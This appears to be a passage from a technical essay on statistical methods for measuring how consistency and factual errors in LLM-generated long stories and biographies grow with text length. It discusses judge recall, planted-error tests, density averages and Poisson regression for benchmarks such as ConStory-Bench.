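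Selection may be stronger at some lengths than at others. In Wan and Chen's system, GPT-5.6 Luna made about 1.6 writing attempts per chapter for 10,000-word stories, but only 1.1 for 100,000-word stories. The figures for single responses also suggest that accepted stories differ from first attempts. If each of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's attempts had a 21% chance of passing, an accepted story would take 4.8 calls on average, but the actual average was only 1.9. Either retries succeed much more often than first attempts, or stories that failed repeatedly were not counted in the average.

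It is safer to keep the first attempt at every prompt, report what share passed the length check, and give the results for accepted texts separately. Truncated texts, which stop because the software reached an output limit, need their own label. Wan and Chen reject them. A truncated story leaves plot threads unresolved, which ConStory-Bench counts as errors, so including it among finished stories could inflate the error count. Its earlier pages can still be used to count the model's errors at those positions.

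### Reporting requested and realised length

If every text is kept, requested and realised lengths will differ, and the exponent depends on which one is used. Suppose a model writes 8,000 words when asked for 10,000, and 16,000 when asked for 40,000. If it makes 8 errors per 10,000 words throughout, the two texts contain 6.4 and 12.8 errors on average. Errors double while the requested length quadruples, so the exponent for requested length is 0.5. The realised length also doubles, so the exponent for realised length is 1. Anyone who looked only at the requested lengths would wrongly conclude that the model's error rate falls as its texts get longer.

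Sorting individual texts by their actual length avoids this mistake, but the model's choice of length then affects the comparison again. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* compares models at matching lengths by sorting responses into bins by word count, regardless of the limit in the prompt. A bin around 280 words can then contain Grok 4's answers under a 1,000-word limit and another model's answers with no limit, so the comparison is between texts of similar length written for different tasks.

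Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients don't take the treatment they were assigned. The usual solution is to compare the groups as assigned. For error curves, this means grouping texts by requested length, so that the length the model actually produces doesn't affect which group a text belongs to, and reporting each group's average error count and average realised length. In the example above, both averages double, which gives the correct exponent of 1. The calculation assumes that the requested length affects the error count only by changing how much text the model writes, which the *MA-Bench* result gives some reason to doubt.

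### Following one text by position

Comparing parts of the same text keeps the prompt and the planned length constant. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) does this with summaries of long documents, measuring where unfaithful statements appear in the output of four models.

Mixing texts of different lengths can distort a comparison between positions, because only long texts have late positions. An average for the fifteenth claim includes only answers with at least fifteen claims, while an average for the third includes many short answers too. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) therefore divides answers into short, medium and long groups before comparing positions. Its group of long answers was too small for statistically significant comparisons between detection methods, so the late positions again have the least data.

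The other difficulty is that different parts of a text serve different purposes. In a 10,000-word story, Wan and Chen's checking window covers the whole text, including the opening, where little has been established that later sentences could contradict, whereas in a 100,000-word novel it covers only the last four chapters, where the plot has to be resolved. The difference in errors between the two windows therefore combines the effect of length with the effect of position in the plot.

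Comparing stories of different planned lengths could help separate the effect of how much the model has already written from the effect of having to write an ending. The second 10,000 words include the ending of a 20,000-word story but come early in a 100,000-word novel. If errors depend only on how much the model has already written, the error density in this stretch should be about the same in both. If it is higher in the shorter story, the likely reason is that endings are harder to write without errors.

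Researchers can also keep the topic and length of the section they check the same while varying the amount of text before it. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200 words about a person's career after 100 to 500 words on another part of the person's life, and checked only the career section.

*LongGenBench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) assigns content to positions at random, so late positions don't systematically get harder requirements. In one task, a model has to describe a 100-floor skyscraper floor by floor, and the prompt might require a gym on a randomly chosen floor, such as the 34th. The benchmark measures whether models follow instructions, but a researcher could plant facts for a contradiction test in the same way. Random placement doesn't prevent models from stopping early, though. Llama 3.1 8B completed 93.5% of the required sections in tasks of about 16,000 tokens and 77.6%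 in tasks of about 32,000.

Making the model continue past its natural stopping point produces text at late positions, but it also changes the task. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) compares two ways of reaching 16,000 tokens. Either the model has to keep writing, or it can stop at any point and the researchers then tell it to continue. The paper describes the second as closer to real use. The judge scores the quality of short windows along the text. An error study could use the same two conditions to check whether late errors come from the length or from forcing the model to keep writing.

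### How many texts are enough

The precision of an error curve depends mainly on the number of errors in the sample. If errors occur independently, the standard error of their count is about the square root of the count. A sample with 100 errors therefore has a standard error of about 10, or 10% of the estimated rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37 errors per ConStory-Bench story, so finding 100 errors would take about 270 stories. GPT-5 averaged 0.09, so finding 100 would take about 1,100 stories.

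For two lengths a factor of four apart, with total error counts *E*₁ and *E*₂ from equally many texts, the estimated exponent is ln(*E*₂/*E*₁)/ln 4. The logarithm of a count *E* has a standard error of about 1/√*E*. With 100 errors at each length, the standard error of the exponent is

√(1/100 + 1/100) / ln 4 ≈ 0.10.

The 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.2 in each direction, which is enough to distinguish an exponent of 1.5 from 1, but not 1.1 from 1. If the lengths are a factor of ten apart, the same number of errors gives a standard error of 0.06, so a wider range of lengths improves precision.

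Short texts determine how many stories the study needs. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 made errors at a constant rate, stories a quarter as long would average about 0.09 errors each, so the study would need about 1,080 of them to find 100 errors. The total amount of text would be the same at both lengths, about 2.4 million words. If the number of stories differs between the two lengths, the formula for the exponent must use errors per story instead of total errors, but the standard error stays the same.

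Far fewer stories are needed if the judge reports more errors. In Wan and Chen's evaluation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's single-response stories had almost 9 reported contradictions each, so 12 stories would provide 100. But a sample that small is risky because errors may cluster in certain stories.

In the earlier example, a writer's 10,000-word stories average 8 errors because half are perfect and half average 16. If errors within the bad half are otherwise independent, the variance between stories is 72, nine times what it would be without clustering. A standard error of 10% then requires about 900 errors, or 113 stories instead of 13. Researchers can allow for clustering by calculating the standard error from the differences between whole stories. Using the same prompts at every length also helps, because a prompt that causes many errors tends to do so in both the shortest and the longest texts.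 Running the same few prompts again helps less than adding new ones, because it shows only how the model handles those few.

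## Finding the errors, and checking that detection does not weaken with length

A person needs many hours to check a 100,000-word novel for contradictions, so most researchers leave the work to a judge. A judge's recall is the share of real errors it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real errors. A judge with low recall can still give a curve of the right shape, but if its recall falls as texts get longer, a writer with a constant error rate appears to improve.

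### How ConStory-Checker works

Li and colleagues built a judge called ConStory-Checker for their benchmark. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and works in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** The model reads the story with separate instructions for each of five categories: timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. The instructions define each subtype and list signs to look for, such as ages that don't fit the passage of time or armies that change size. The model extracts passages that might be part of a contradiction.
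2. **Pairing.** It compares the extracted passages two at a time and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. **Evidence.** For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions in the story, the type of error and the reason the passages conflict.
4. **Report.** It writes all this in a fixed format that a program can read and count.

Extraction keeps the number of pairs manageable. Twenty extracted passages make 190 pairs, while the 500 or so sentences of a story make almost 125,000. However, the later steps can't find an error if the model failed to extract one of the two passages involved.

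The quotations let a person or a program confirm that both passages exist, but they don't show that the judge has understood the passages. In the example of the ruined opera house, the story may not contradict itself, even though both quotations are genuine.

Comparing sentences without their context is a very poor way to find errors. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tried this on short stories, half of which contained a planted plot hole. They ran every ordered pair of sentences through a model trained to recognise contradictory statements. The model classified 53% of the stories correctly as flawed or sound, when guessing would give 50%, and it almost never located the error. Many sentences look contradictory in isolation but make sense within the story, for example when a door is locked in one scene and open in the next. A judge therefore needs the surrounding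 story, and needing that context makes long texts hard to judge.

### The test on 1,000 planted errors

To test ConStory-Checker, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each of five categories. Two professional web novelists searched the same stories for comparison.

| Category | Planted errors found by ConStory-Checker | Planted errors found by the novelists, on average |
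|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | 60.5% | 24.2% |
| Factual detail | 62.5% | 6.8% |
| Narrative style | 35.0% | 9.0% |
| Timeline and plot | 60.0% | 20.3% |
| World-building | 57.0% | 9.0% |
| All | 55.0% | 13.9% |

ConStory-Checker made 622 reports, of which 550 matched a planted error, so its recall was 0.550 and its precision 0.884. The novelists' precision was 0.660. The paper gives two figures for the novelists' overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the checker's score is much higher than both. The text gives 0.281, with 171 errors found, while the table gives 0.229, with an average of 138.5 found. The table's figures are consistent with one another. The 0.281 is also the novelists' score for timeline errors alone, so it may have been copied from the wrong row, though that would not explain the 171.

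The novelists are a weak baseline, though. They received one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, which leaves about six minutes per story if they worked ten hours a day. The nine English students whom Ahuja and colleagues recruited did much better on short stories. They matched the best model's accuracy of 76%, with higher precision but lower recall. The students usually erred by overlooking a detail. The models more often raised false alarms, for instance by treating a character's bluff or a fairy tale's magic as an error.

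The checker's own scores are also uncertain, because some planted errors may not be real contradictions. When Ahuja and colleagues planted errors automatically and showed each to at least three people, only about 70% passed. Li and colleagues describe no such check. If 300 of their 1,000 planted errors were not real contradictions, and the checker reported none of those, its recall would be 79% instead of 55%. Its precision may also be higher than 0.884, because Qwen surely made some unintended errors in these stories, and correctly reporting one counted as a false alarm.

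For an error curve, the more serious gap is that the test gives a single recall for all 200 stories rather than one for each length. Recall could change with length even if the checker found each type of error as well in long stories as in short ones. In the category results, the checker finds only 35% of style shifts, so overall recall would fall if these made up a larger share of the errors in long stories.

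### Checking facts one at a time

FActScore, a widely used method from 2023 for finding factual errors, splits a text into atomic facts and compares each one with a single Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues describe two weaknesses. First, if a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly states that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, FActScore counts an error because Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't say so. Second, splitting the text can produce a statement such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which can't be checked without knowing which film is meant.

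SAFE, a method from 2024, rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, discards facts it classifies as irrelevant and runs five Google searches for each remaining fact. This takes almost 29 minutes and costs about $0.49 per text. The extra searches can also cause mistakes. SAFE rejected the true statement that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations because the searches kept returning a line about 50 nominations across all awards.

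Zhao and colleagues' own checker, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), combines the two approaches. As described earlier, it checks facts against Wikipedia first and uses Google only for those that the Wikipedia page doesn't support. GPT-3.5 splits the text into facts, and a Llama model compares them with Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini then rewrites each remaining fact to stand alone, writes one Google query, and compares the fact with the titles and snippets of the top five results. BAFE takes about seven minutes and costs about $0.07 per text.

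To compare the three methods, Zhao and colleagues had three people with internet access check 786 facts from 18 biographies, and took the majority verdict as correct. BAFE matched this verdict on 89.31% of the facts, SAFE on 84.48% and FActScore on 69.97%. The annotators were unanimous on only 685 facts (87%), partly because some statements were ambiguous. One statement was that Ramesses III established the stability of Egypt, and the annotators disagreed about whether defending the country against invaders was enough to make it true.

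An agreement rate can overstate how well a checker finds errors when most facts are true. If 10% of a text's facts are false, a checker that accepts every fact agrees with the annotators 90% of the time but finds no errors. Fewer than 10% of facts failed in Zhao and colleagues' own experiments on length, so the share of facts that BAFE misjudges may be as large as the share that are false.

False alarms can make an increase in errors look smaller than it is. Suppose a checker flags 90% of false statements and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If the share of false statements doubles from 2% to 4% as texts get longer, the share of statements it flags rises only from 6.7% to 8.4%.

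Facts in longer texts may also be harder to check, since a longer biography has room for more obscure details. BAFE would then reject true statements more often in longer texts, making the writing model seem less accurate as length increases. FActScore should be more prone to this because it uses only one page.

### Judges that miss more in longer texts

A judge looking for contradictions has to consider the whole story, so length can reduce its recall. Ahuja and colleagues found signs of this even in short stories. They took a fact from the first act of a human-written story, had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. The judges then classified each story as containing an error or not. When the average length rose from 731 to 2,703 words, accuracy fell from 70% to 61% for OpenAI's o1 and from 76% to 56%, close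 to guessing, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The longer stories were all fairy tales, while the shorter ones also included myths and historical fiction, so length may not explain the whole drop. The models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current judges perform.

More recent judges weaken with length on some datasets but not on others. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, surveys and stories. The best combination of model and instructions agreed with human experts 67% of the time, and the average over 32 combinations was 56%. For four of the stronger judges, they also compared agreement on the shortest and longest quarters of each of the six datasets. Agreement generally fell with length on three datasets, peaked at medium lengths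 on another, and showed no consistent decline on the remaining two, one of which was creative writing.

These scores can't be used as recall, because none of the tasks asked judges to list errors, and most asked them to rate or rank whole texts. The scores do suggest that a length effect measured on one kind of text may not apply to another. A long text can also mislead a judge. One 12,000-token answer about simulating an electric field spent only a few sentences on the actual question, but Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

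Some judgments failed completely because the input was too long for the model or the model refused the task. Chen and colleagues counted these as wrong answers. In an error count, a failed judgment could be mistaken for a finding of no errors, most often with the longest stories. Wan and Chen therefore score a story only if the judge completes all five categories.

Wan and Chen encountered the problem when they had a judge read complete stories that an earlier version of their system had written from 20 prompts.

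| Story length | Contradictions reported | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Subtypes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 3.7 | 1.78 | 3.1 |
| 50,000 words | 6.8 | 1.32 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 words | 9.3 | 0.91 | 5.1 |

Between the shortest and longest stories, the number of reported contradictions grew with a length exponent of about 0.57, so the number per word fell by half. Wan and Chen conclude that the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text. The table alone could also mean that the writer got much better as the novel went on, but their later counts over shorter stretches of text showed no comparable fall, which supports their explanation. If the writer's true error rate was constant, the judge's recall at 100,000 words was about half of its recall at 20,000.

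### Judging only the last 10,000 words

Wan and Chen solve this with the window mentioned earlier. The judge reads the whole story but reports only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. A marker shows where the window begins, and the judge must copy the later of the two conflicting passages word for word from the text after it. If the judge can't, it must leave out the error. Wan and Chen then divide the number of errors by the number of words in the window.

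This way, the judge searches about the same amount of text for errors at every length. Even small differences in window size can matter, because the judge reports fewer errors per word in larger windows. Wan and Chen compared their system with one that works from a running summary. In the 20,000-word stories, the last seven chapters came to 10,500 words for their system and 9,300 for the other. The smaller window would have made the other system look worse, so they checked the last eight chapters of its stories instead.

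Counting errors in windows of a fixed length may still underestimate how fast errors increase. If a judge tends to stop after listing about ten problems, it will miss a larger share of them when the writing gets worse. An increase from 8 to 16 real errors per window might then show up as an increase from 7 to 11.

The subtype for abandoned plot elements is an exception to the rule about the window. The judge looks for them in the whole story, because no later passage contradicts a dropped thread, but Wan and Chen still divide the count by the number of words in the window. For a 100,000-word novel, they thus divide the number of threads dropped over 40 chapters by the length of about four chapters. Between 10,000 and 100,000 words, this subtype's share of all reports rises from 5.1% to 11.8% for their system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 15.0% to 26.4% with GPT-5.6 Luna. A growth curve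 should leave this subtype out or divide its count by the length of the whole story.

The method measures the error rate at the end of a story, not the total for the whole story. To estimate the total, researchers could judge each new 10,000-word stretch together with everything before it. For a 100,000-word novel, the judge would read 550,000 words per category instead of 100,000, and the amount of reading would grow roughly with the square of the length.

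### Planting errors at known distances

With a window, the judge has less text to search for errors, but it still has to recall or find the earlier passage that an error contradicts, which may be 90,000 words back. Wan and Chen tested this by inserting pairs of openly contradictory statements into stories written by their system. They always put the second statement inside the window, and put the first just before the window, halfway through the preceding text, or in the opening chapter. Each pair carried a unique marker, so a program could search the judge's output for that marker to check whether the judge had found the pair.

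They planted 30 contradictions at each of four text lengths from 10,000 to 100,000 words. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found all 120, including those whose halves were about 101,000 words apart, and put 119 in the right category. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge found 93% at 10,000 and 20,000 words but only 53% at 50,000 and 100,000. Whether recall falls with length therefore depends on the judge, so anyone who changes the judge has to repeat the test.

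The judge found all 30 contradictions at 100,000 words, but a sample that small is also compatible with a true recall of about 90%. A more important limitation is that the planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, as Wan and Chen point out. A judge may detect an odd inserted sentence and then search for the statement it contradicts, while a natural contradiction, such as a journey that takes two days in one chapter and a week in another, doesn't stand out. When a judge finds every planted error at every length, the test can't show whether subtler errors become harder to find in longer texts. A better test would include errors subtle enough that the judge misses some even in short stories.

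Wan and Chen also planted 24 pairs of statements that did not contradict each other. The judge flagged 25% of them as the type of contradiction they were designed to resemble, and 79% as some kind of error, usually a shift of style caused by the inserted text. False alarms of the intended type occurred in none of the six pairs at 10,000 words and in two of the six at each greater length. With so few cases, this difference could easily be chance, but an increase in false alarms in longer stories would affect the curve.

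Clearer instructions can reduce some false alarms. When Wan and Chen used a different judge to train a small model, they told the judge not to count characters' lies, disputed testimony, dreams, figurative language or established supernatural rules as contradictions. Li and colleagues list as a limitation that ConStory-Checker cannot distinguish a deliberate contradiction, such as one that prepares a surprise ending, from a mistake.

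### Counting reports or counting types

An instance count overstates the number of separate mistakes, because the judge can report one mistake under several subtypes. It filed each planted contradiction under about four on average. The same thing happens with natural errors. In a horror story by Wan and Chen's system, Bishop Armitage becomes Bishop Haldane in a later chapter, and the judge reported this both as a memory contradiction and as a confusion of names. The overcount doesn't affect the length exponent if the average number of subtypes per error is the same at every length.

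Wan and Chen consider the subtype count more conservative. It removes repeated reports of the same type but not duplicates across types, so the renamed bishop adds two to both counts.

For measuring growth, the subtype count's ceiling of 19 matters more. Suppose a story contains *E* errors on average, and they occur independently and are spread evenly over the 19 subtypes. The expected number of subtypes that occur at least once is then

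19 · (1 − exp(−*E*/19)).

With 5 errors, this gives 4.4 subtypes. With 20 errors it gives 12.4, and with 80 errors 18.7. If a writer makes errors at a constant rate, quadrupling the length quadruples the errors, but the exponent calculated from subtypes would appear to be 0.75 from 5 to 20 errors and 0.30 from 20 to 80. In practice the curve flattens sooner, because some types, such as forgotten abilities, hardly ever occur. In Wan and Chen's whole-story counts, the exponent between 20,000 and 100,000 words is about 0.31 for subtypes and 0.57 for instances.

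According to Wan and Chen, the released ConStory-Bench code counts error subtypes, which puts a ceiling on each story's count. The ceiling probably makes little difference to the results Li and colleagues published, because every model in their main comparison averaged less than one error per story. It makes a large difference when researchers apply the code to novels or use a judge that reports more errors.

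### Correcting the curve for missed errors

If researchers know a judge's precision and recall at each length, they can correct its counts. Multiplying the number of reports by precision gives the number of real errors among them. Dividing by recall then adds the errors the judge missed:

true errors ≈ reports × precision / recall.

If the judge reports the same error several times, the result also has to be divided by the average number of reports per error.

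The weaker judge in Wan and Chen's trial shows how much this matters. Suppose a writer makes 8 errors per 10,000 words at every length, so that a 20,000-word story contains 16 errors and a 100,000-word novel contains 80. With a recall of 93% for the story and 53% for the novel, and no false alarms, the judge reports about 15 and 42. The length is five times as great, but the reports grow only by a factor of 2.85, so the apparent exponent is

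ln 2.85 / ln 5 ≈ 0.65.

So a writer with a constant error rate appears to improve substantially. Dividing the number of reported errors by the recall at each length restores the counts of 16 and 80 and the exponent of 1. More generally, if precision is constant, the judge changes the exponent by ln(*r*₂/*r*₁)/ln *k*, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are its recall at the shorter and longer lengths and *k* is the ratio of the longer length to the shorter.

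Imperfect precision can also distort the curve. Suppose a judge finds every error but raises four false alarms per story, regardless of length. For the same writer, it reports 20 and 84 errors, which gives an exponent of 0.89. If false alarms instead grow faster than the text, perhaps because a longer story contains more pairs of passages that merely look contradictory, the exponent comes out too high.

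Uncertainty in the recall estimates carries over to the corrected exponent. If recall at each of the two lengths were estimated from 30 planted errors, this would add a standard error of about 0.11 to the exponent, about as much as the chance variation from counting 100 errors at each length. With 100 planted errors per length, the added standard error would be 0.06.

It also assumes that the judge finds natural errors as easily as planted ones, or at least that length affects both in the same way. Another of Wan and Chen's checks provides some evidence on the first point. They had the same judge read 20 stories of about 10,000 words twice, once with every chapter marked as part of the window and once with no marker. The judge's instructions were to report only errors after the marker, so it could not follow them properly without one. Wan and Chen then checked all the reports by hand. Of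 the real errors found in either run, the judge found about 91% in the marked run and about 38% in the unmarked run.

These figures allow a rough estimate of recall for natural errors. The two shares add up to 129%, so the runs must overlap on about 29% of the pooled errors. The marked run therefore found about 76% (29/38) of the errors that the unmarked run found, and this was also its overall recall if the two runs missed errors independently. Its real recall is probably lower, because two runs of the same judge tend to find the same easy errors. Even 76% is well below the near-perfect score on planted contradictions, so correcting natural error counts with recall figures from conspicuous planted errors would give totals that are too low.

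Researchers can check whether recall falls with length without planting errors. They can give a judge the first 10,000 words of a long novel, then the whole novel with the same instructions, and compare the errors it reports in the opening 10,000 words. The opening contains the same contradictions both times, so if the judge reports fewer of them when it reads the whole novel, length has reduced its recall. This works only for contradictions between passages in the opening, so researchers still need planted errors to test whether the judge can connect passages that are far apart.

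## Estimating the growth curve

The data for each text are its length and the number of errors the judge found. Most papers summarise these data as an average error density. There are two ways to calculate that average, and for one system in ConStory-Bench the results differ by more than half.

### Two averages of the same density

Li and colleagues define the density of story *i*, with *e*ᵢ errors and *w*ᵢ words, as

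*d*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ / 10,000).

A model's score is the mean of *d*ᵢ over all its stories, so a story of 500 words counts as much as one of 10,000. The alternative is to divide the total number of errors in all the stories by their total number of words.

An appendix to their paper illustrates the calculation with five stories:

| Story | Words | Errors | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
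| 1 | 8,000 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling gives 6 errors in 32,800 words, or 1.83 per 10,000. The appendix presents this as the overall density, although the definition in the main text gives 1.43, the mean of the last column.

The per-story mean is very sensitive to short texts. If Story 5 had a single error, its density would be 12.5 and the mean would rise from 1.43 to 3.93, while the pooled density would rise only from 1.83 to 2.13. Pooling is therefore better for estimating how many errors a given amount of a model's writing contains. The choice hardly matters when all texts have about the same length, as with Wan and Chen's stories, which they accept only if the length is within 20% of the target.

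### Looking for a length effect in published averages

The gap between the two averages contains information about growth. If *w* is in units of 10,000 words, each story's error count is its density times its length. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Therefore

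mean count = mean density × mean length + covariance of density and length.

In the five-story example, the mean count is 1.2 and the product of the means is 1.43 × 0.656 = 0.94, so the covariance is 0.26. The longer stories have higher densities.

When errors grow in proportion to length, density doesn't depend on length and the covariance should be close to zero. Anyone can check this from three averages, without access to the stories. Li and colleagues don't report the covariance, but their main results table contains all three. The last two columns below are calculated from these averages.

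| Model | Mean density | Mean length in words | Mean count | Mean density × mean length | Pooled density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.102 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.464 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.40 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.896 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.185 | 0.69 |

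For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the product is 0.464 and the actual mean count is 0.37, so the covariance is about −0.09, meaning that density tended to be higher in its shorter stories. The product exceeds the actual mean count for 19 of the 21 systems in the published table. For the other two, Grok 4 and GPT-4o, the figures agree within rounding.

The choice of average also affects the ranking. LongWriter-Zero, a model trained for very long outputs, does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on mean density but slightly better on pooled density.

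The published table seems to mix the two averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5's densities for the five error categories add up to 0.416, which is well below its overall density of 0.520 but close to its pooled density of 0.41. The category densities also add up to the pooled density, within rounding, for every other system except Doubao 1.6 and LongAlign-13B. The category columns are therefore probably pooled densities, while the overall column is a mean over stories. This agreement also supports the covariance calculation, because the category figures have an extra decimal place.

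The negative covariances suggest length exponents below 1, but a handful of very short outputs could also produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 54 texts of under 1,000 words. Eleven 500-word texts with one reported error each would explain the whole gap between its two averages, and so would about four 200-word texts with one each. At the pooled rate, 54 texts of 500 words would contain about one error, so the short texts would need an unusually high error rate, or the judge would have to report unusually many false alarms in them. False alarms could account for part of the difference. In the test with planted errors, about 12% of the checker's reports didn't match a planted error. If the same share of the reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5's texts are false alarms, and a short text is as likely to have one as a long text, the 54 texts would have two or three.

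The short outputs may have more to do with the prompts than with the models. Of the 33 systems whose lengths Li and colleagues list, 16 wrote between 40 and 60 texts of under 1,000 words. One of them is Qwen3-32B, which otherwise almost always wrote more than 5,000 words. These similar counts suggest that a few dozen prompts lead most models to write something short. A sensible check is to recalculate both averages without these texts.

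The released code counts error subtypes rather than individual errors. This also misses more errors in long stories than in short ones, but it is a less likely explanation. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the 19 subtypes, with an average of 0.37 errors, it misses only about 1% of them. It could matter more if errors of the same subtype tend to occur together. The measured error density of longer stories would also be lower if the judge missed a larger share of their errors.

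### Why a correlation does not measure growth

Li and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate linearly with length, citing a correlation between length and errors of *r* = 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They describe DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as having the "stronger dependency" on length.

The value of 0.973 can't describe individual stories. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp averaged 0.15 errors per story, so most stories had none, and whether a particular story had one was largely a matter of chance. Suppose its errors were exactly proportional to length and otherwise independent, so that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events. With a mean count μ, and a standard deviation of length equal to *c* times the mean length, the correlation across stories is

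*r* = μ*c* / √(μ + μ²*c*²).

If the standard deviation is 1,500 words, *c* is 0.40 and *r* is about 0.15. If the standard deviation equaled the mean length, *r* would still be only 0.36.

The correlation must therefore describe averages over groups of stories. The caption of the paper's figure and the project page by Li and colleagues support this, since both describe the lines as average error counts per story in each length bin. Averaging over hundreds of stories removes most of the chance variation, which makes a high correlation easy to get. The exact calculation is unclear, because the file list in Picrew's *ConStory-Bench*, the project's code repository, includes scripts for error densities, correlations between error types, and positions in the text, but none for the correlation with length.

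Even a correlation near 1 between length and error count would not show that growth is linear, because a curve can be nearly straight over the range measured. With average counts taken every 1,000 words from 1,000 to 5,000, the correlation is 0.995 for the worsening writer introduced earlier, whose exponent is 1.5, and 0.994 for the improving writer, whose exponent is 0.5.

The correlation also depends on how many errors a model makes, so a lower correlation does not necessarily mean slower growth. If DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp made ten times as many errors at every length, the story-level correlation in the calculation above would rise from 0.15 to 0.44, but the exponent would still be 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lower figure may be due to a lack of short stories. Only 133 of its 1,998 texts are under 5,000 words, and at its pooled rate they would contain about 11 errors in total. The lower half of its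 curve is therefore mostly noise, and a few short texts with many errors could flatten it.

### Fitting a slope to the counts

The exponent itself can come from a Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the expected error count as a sum:

ln(expected errors) = *a* + *b* · ln(length) + *u*.

Here *a* is the model's general error level, *u* adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt, and *b* is the length exponent. Doubling the length multiplies the expected number of errors by 2ᵇ, so if *b* is 1.2, the expected number is 2.3 times as high and the error density is 15% higher. Some analysts include ln(length) as an offset, with its coefficient fixed at 1, and then add ln(length) again as a separate variable. The coefficient of the added variable is *b* − 1, so a value of 0.2 means that *b* is 1.2.

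Each model needs its own *a* and *b*. GPT-5 and GPT-4o have the same average error count, although GPT-5's stories are about seven times as long. A single line through the two would therefore have a slope of zero, even if each model's errors grew in proportion to length.

With the prompt adjustment, the slope comes from comparing texts written from the same prompt, so the adjustment works best when every prompt appears at several lengths. ConStory-Bench's Group Relative Rank is also meant to account for prompt difficulty. It ranks the models' stories for each prompt by words / (1 + errors), which rewards length as well as consistency. For example, a 9,000-word story with one error scores 4,500, while a flawless 4,000-word story scores 4,000. The rank is reasonable for choosing a model that finishes its stories, but it can't be used to estimate how errors grow.

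If the researchers asked for specific lengths, they can keep the assigned groups intact by running two regressions on requested length, one for the error count and one for the realised length, and dividing the first slope by the second. In the earlier example of a model that writes twice as much when asked for four times as much, both slopes are 0.5, so the exponent is 1.

Stories with no errors must stay in the data. They are often the majority, but that doesn't by itself call for a special model, since a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.15 already predicts that 86% of stories have no errors. Two common shortcuts can greatly underestimate the exponent. Suppose a writer's average count rises from 0.1 to 0.4 when length quadruples, so the true exponent is 1. An ordinary regression on ln(count + 1), which avoids taking the logarithm of zero, gives a slope of 0.14. Dropping the stories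 without errors and comparing the averages of the rest gives 0.10.

Some models also include an extra share of zeros, for texts that could not have produced a count. In this field, the usual cause would be a failed judgment stored as "no errors", and it is better to find and remove those cases than to model them.

Clustering is a more serious problem. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but errors tend to occur in the same stories, which makes the variance larger. In GLM-4.6's stories, for example, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.533 between characterisation errors and errors of factual detail. Negative binomial regression allows for this by setting the variance to μ + αμ², where μ is the mean and α measures the clustering. For the earlier writer with a mean of 8 errors and a variance of 72, α is 1. When the mean is 0.15, the same α increases the variance by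 only 15%, so the choice between Poisson and negative binomial regression matters mainly for novels and for judges that report many errors.

Neither regression gives a trustworthy confidence interval if it treats texts from the same prompt as unrelated. A simple remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts. For a study with 100 prompts, a program draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all of a prompt's texts each time that prompt is drawn, then fits the regression and records the slope, *b*. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded slopes form the interval. To compare two models, the program should record the difference between their slopes in each repetition, because both models wrote from the same prompts.

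### A worked example

Suppose a model writes a story of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 words from each of eight prompts, and a judge finds these errors:

| Prompt | 2,500 words | 5,000 words | 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 20 |

The pooled densities are 2.0, 2.0 and 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. Because every prompt appears at exactly the same lengths, the prompt adjustments cancel in a Poisson regression and the slope depends only on the totals. Real texts don't match their target lengths exactly, so in practice a program has to fit the regression.

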